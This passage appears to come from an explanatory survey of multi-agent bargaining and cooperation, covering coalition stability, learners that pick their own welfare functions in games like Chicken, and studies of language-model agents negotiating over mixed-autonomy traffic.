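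With more than two owners, a group may break up even under a rule that everyone considers fair. Garrido-Merchán recommends checking whether any subgroup could do better by leaving. Suppose any two of three owners can earn 10 together, and all three can also earn only 10. Each pair would have to receive at least 10 to stay, which requires a total of 15, so no division of the 10 keeps all three together.

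### Choosing a welfare function out of self-interest

In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) let learners choose their own welfare functions. They begin with a problem in methods like LOLA, which roughly assume that the other player will respond in its own best interest. In Chicken, a driver who assumes this will stay on course, expecting the other to give way, and if both drivers do so, they crash.

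In a welfare equilibrium, each player still assumes the other will respond selfishly, but chooses the strategy that maximises a welfare function. Levi and colleagues consider three such functions: the player's own reward, the lower of the two rewards, and the negative of the gap between them, which is highest when the rewards are equal. In one game, each player gets −30 if both maximise their own reward and 0 if neither does. If only one does, it gets −6.24 and the other gets −11.24. A player therefore earns more by using either of the other two functions, whichever function the other player chooses.

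The best function varies between games, so Levi and colleagues' algorithm treats the choice as a bandit problem. It tries different functions over many episodes and increasingly uses those that bring the agent itself the most reward. In Chicken, it learned to maximise its own reward against a simple learner that gives way. Against a copy of itself, it switched to a mixture of the other two functions and avoided the crash.

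Levi and colleagues didn't test the sum or the product, but we can work out the outcome in the running game if players don't randomise. A selfish partner always plays D, so a player maximising either objective would choose C, because (C, D) has a larger sum and product than (D, D). Two such players would both choose C and get 4 each, which is better than either had planned for. But a player who switched to maximising its own reward would get 10, so an algorithm that selects functions by their payoff to the agent would select neither the sum nor the product. Choosing a welfare function helps in Chicken, where a clash hurts both players, but it doesn't remove the incentive to defect.

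### Language models as bargainers

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) tests similar questions with language models that negotiate in words, one representing automated vehicles and the other human-driven ones. Pairs in which both agents were instructed to be fair reached agreement at least 99% of the time. Pairs with one fair and one aggressive agent agreed less often, and pairs with two aggressive agents agreed least often. The mixed pairs did better when the fair agent represented the automated vehicles.

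*Sharing the Road* (2026), a similar study, found that this choice of role changed the agreement rate by about 29 percentage points, or 16 if the agents had no specialist knowledge of traffic. As in the asymmetric Coin Game, it matters which side has which objective. Mutual fairness also had a drawback, because agents that made concessions left some road space unused, whereas aggressive agents could use much of the available space when they managed to agree.

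Agents from different developers can do better together than copies of the same model. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a pair of 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, scored 79.8% on joint efficiency when their goals conflicted strongly. Pairs of the same model scored 68.2% and 63.7%. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible. Unlike Stastny and colleagues' agents, these models could talk during the game, and nobody had trained them to maximise incompatible welfare functions.
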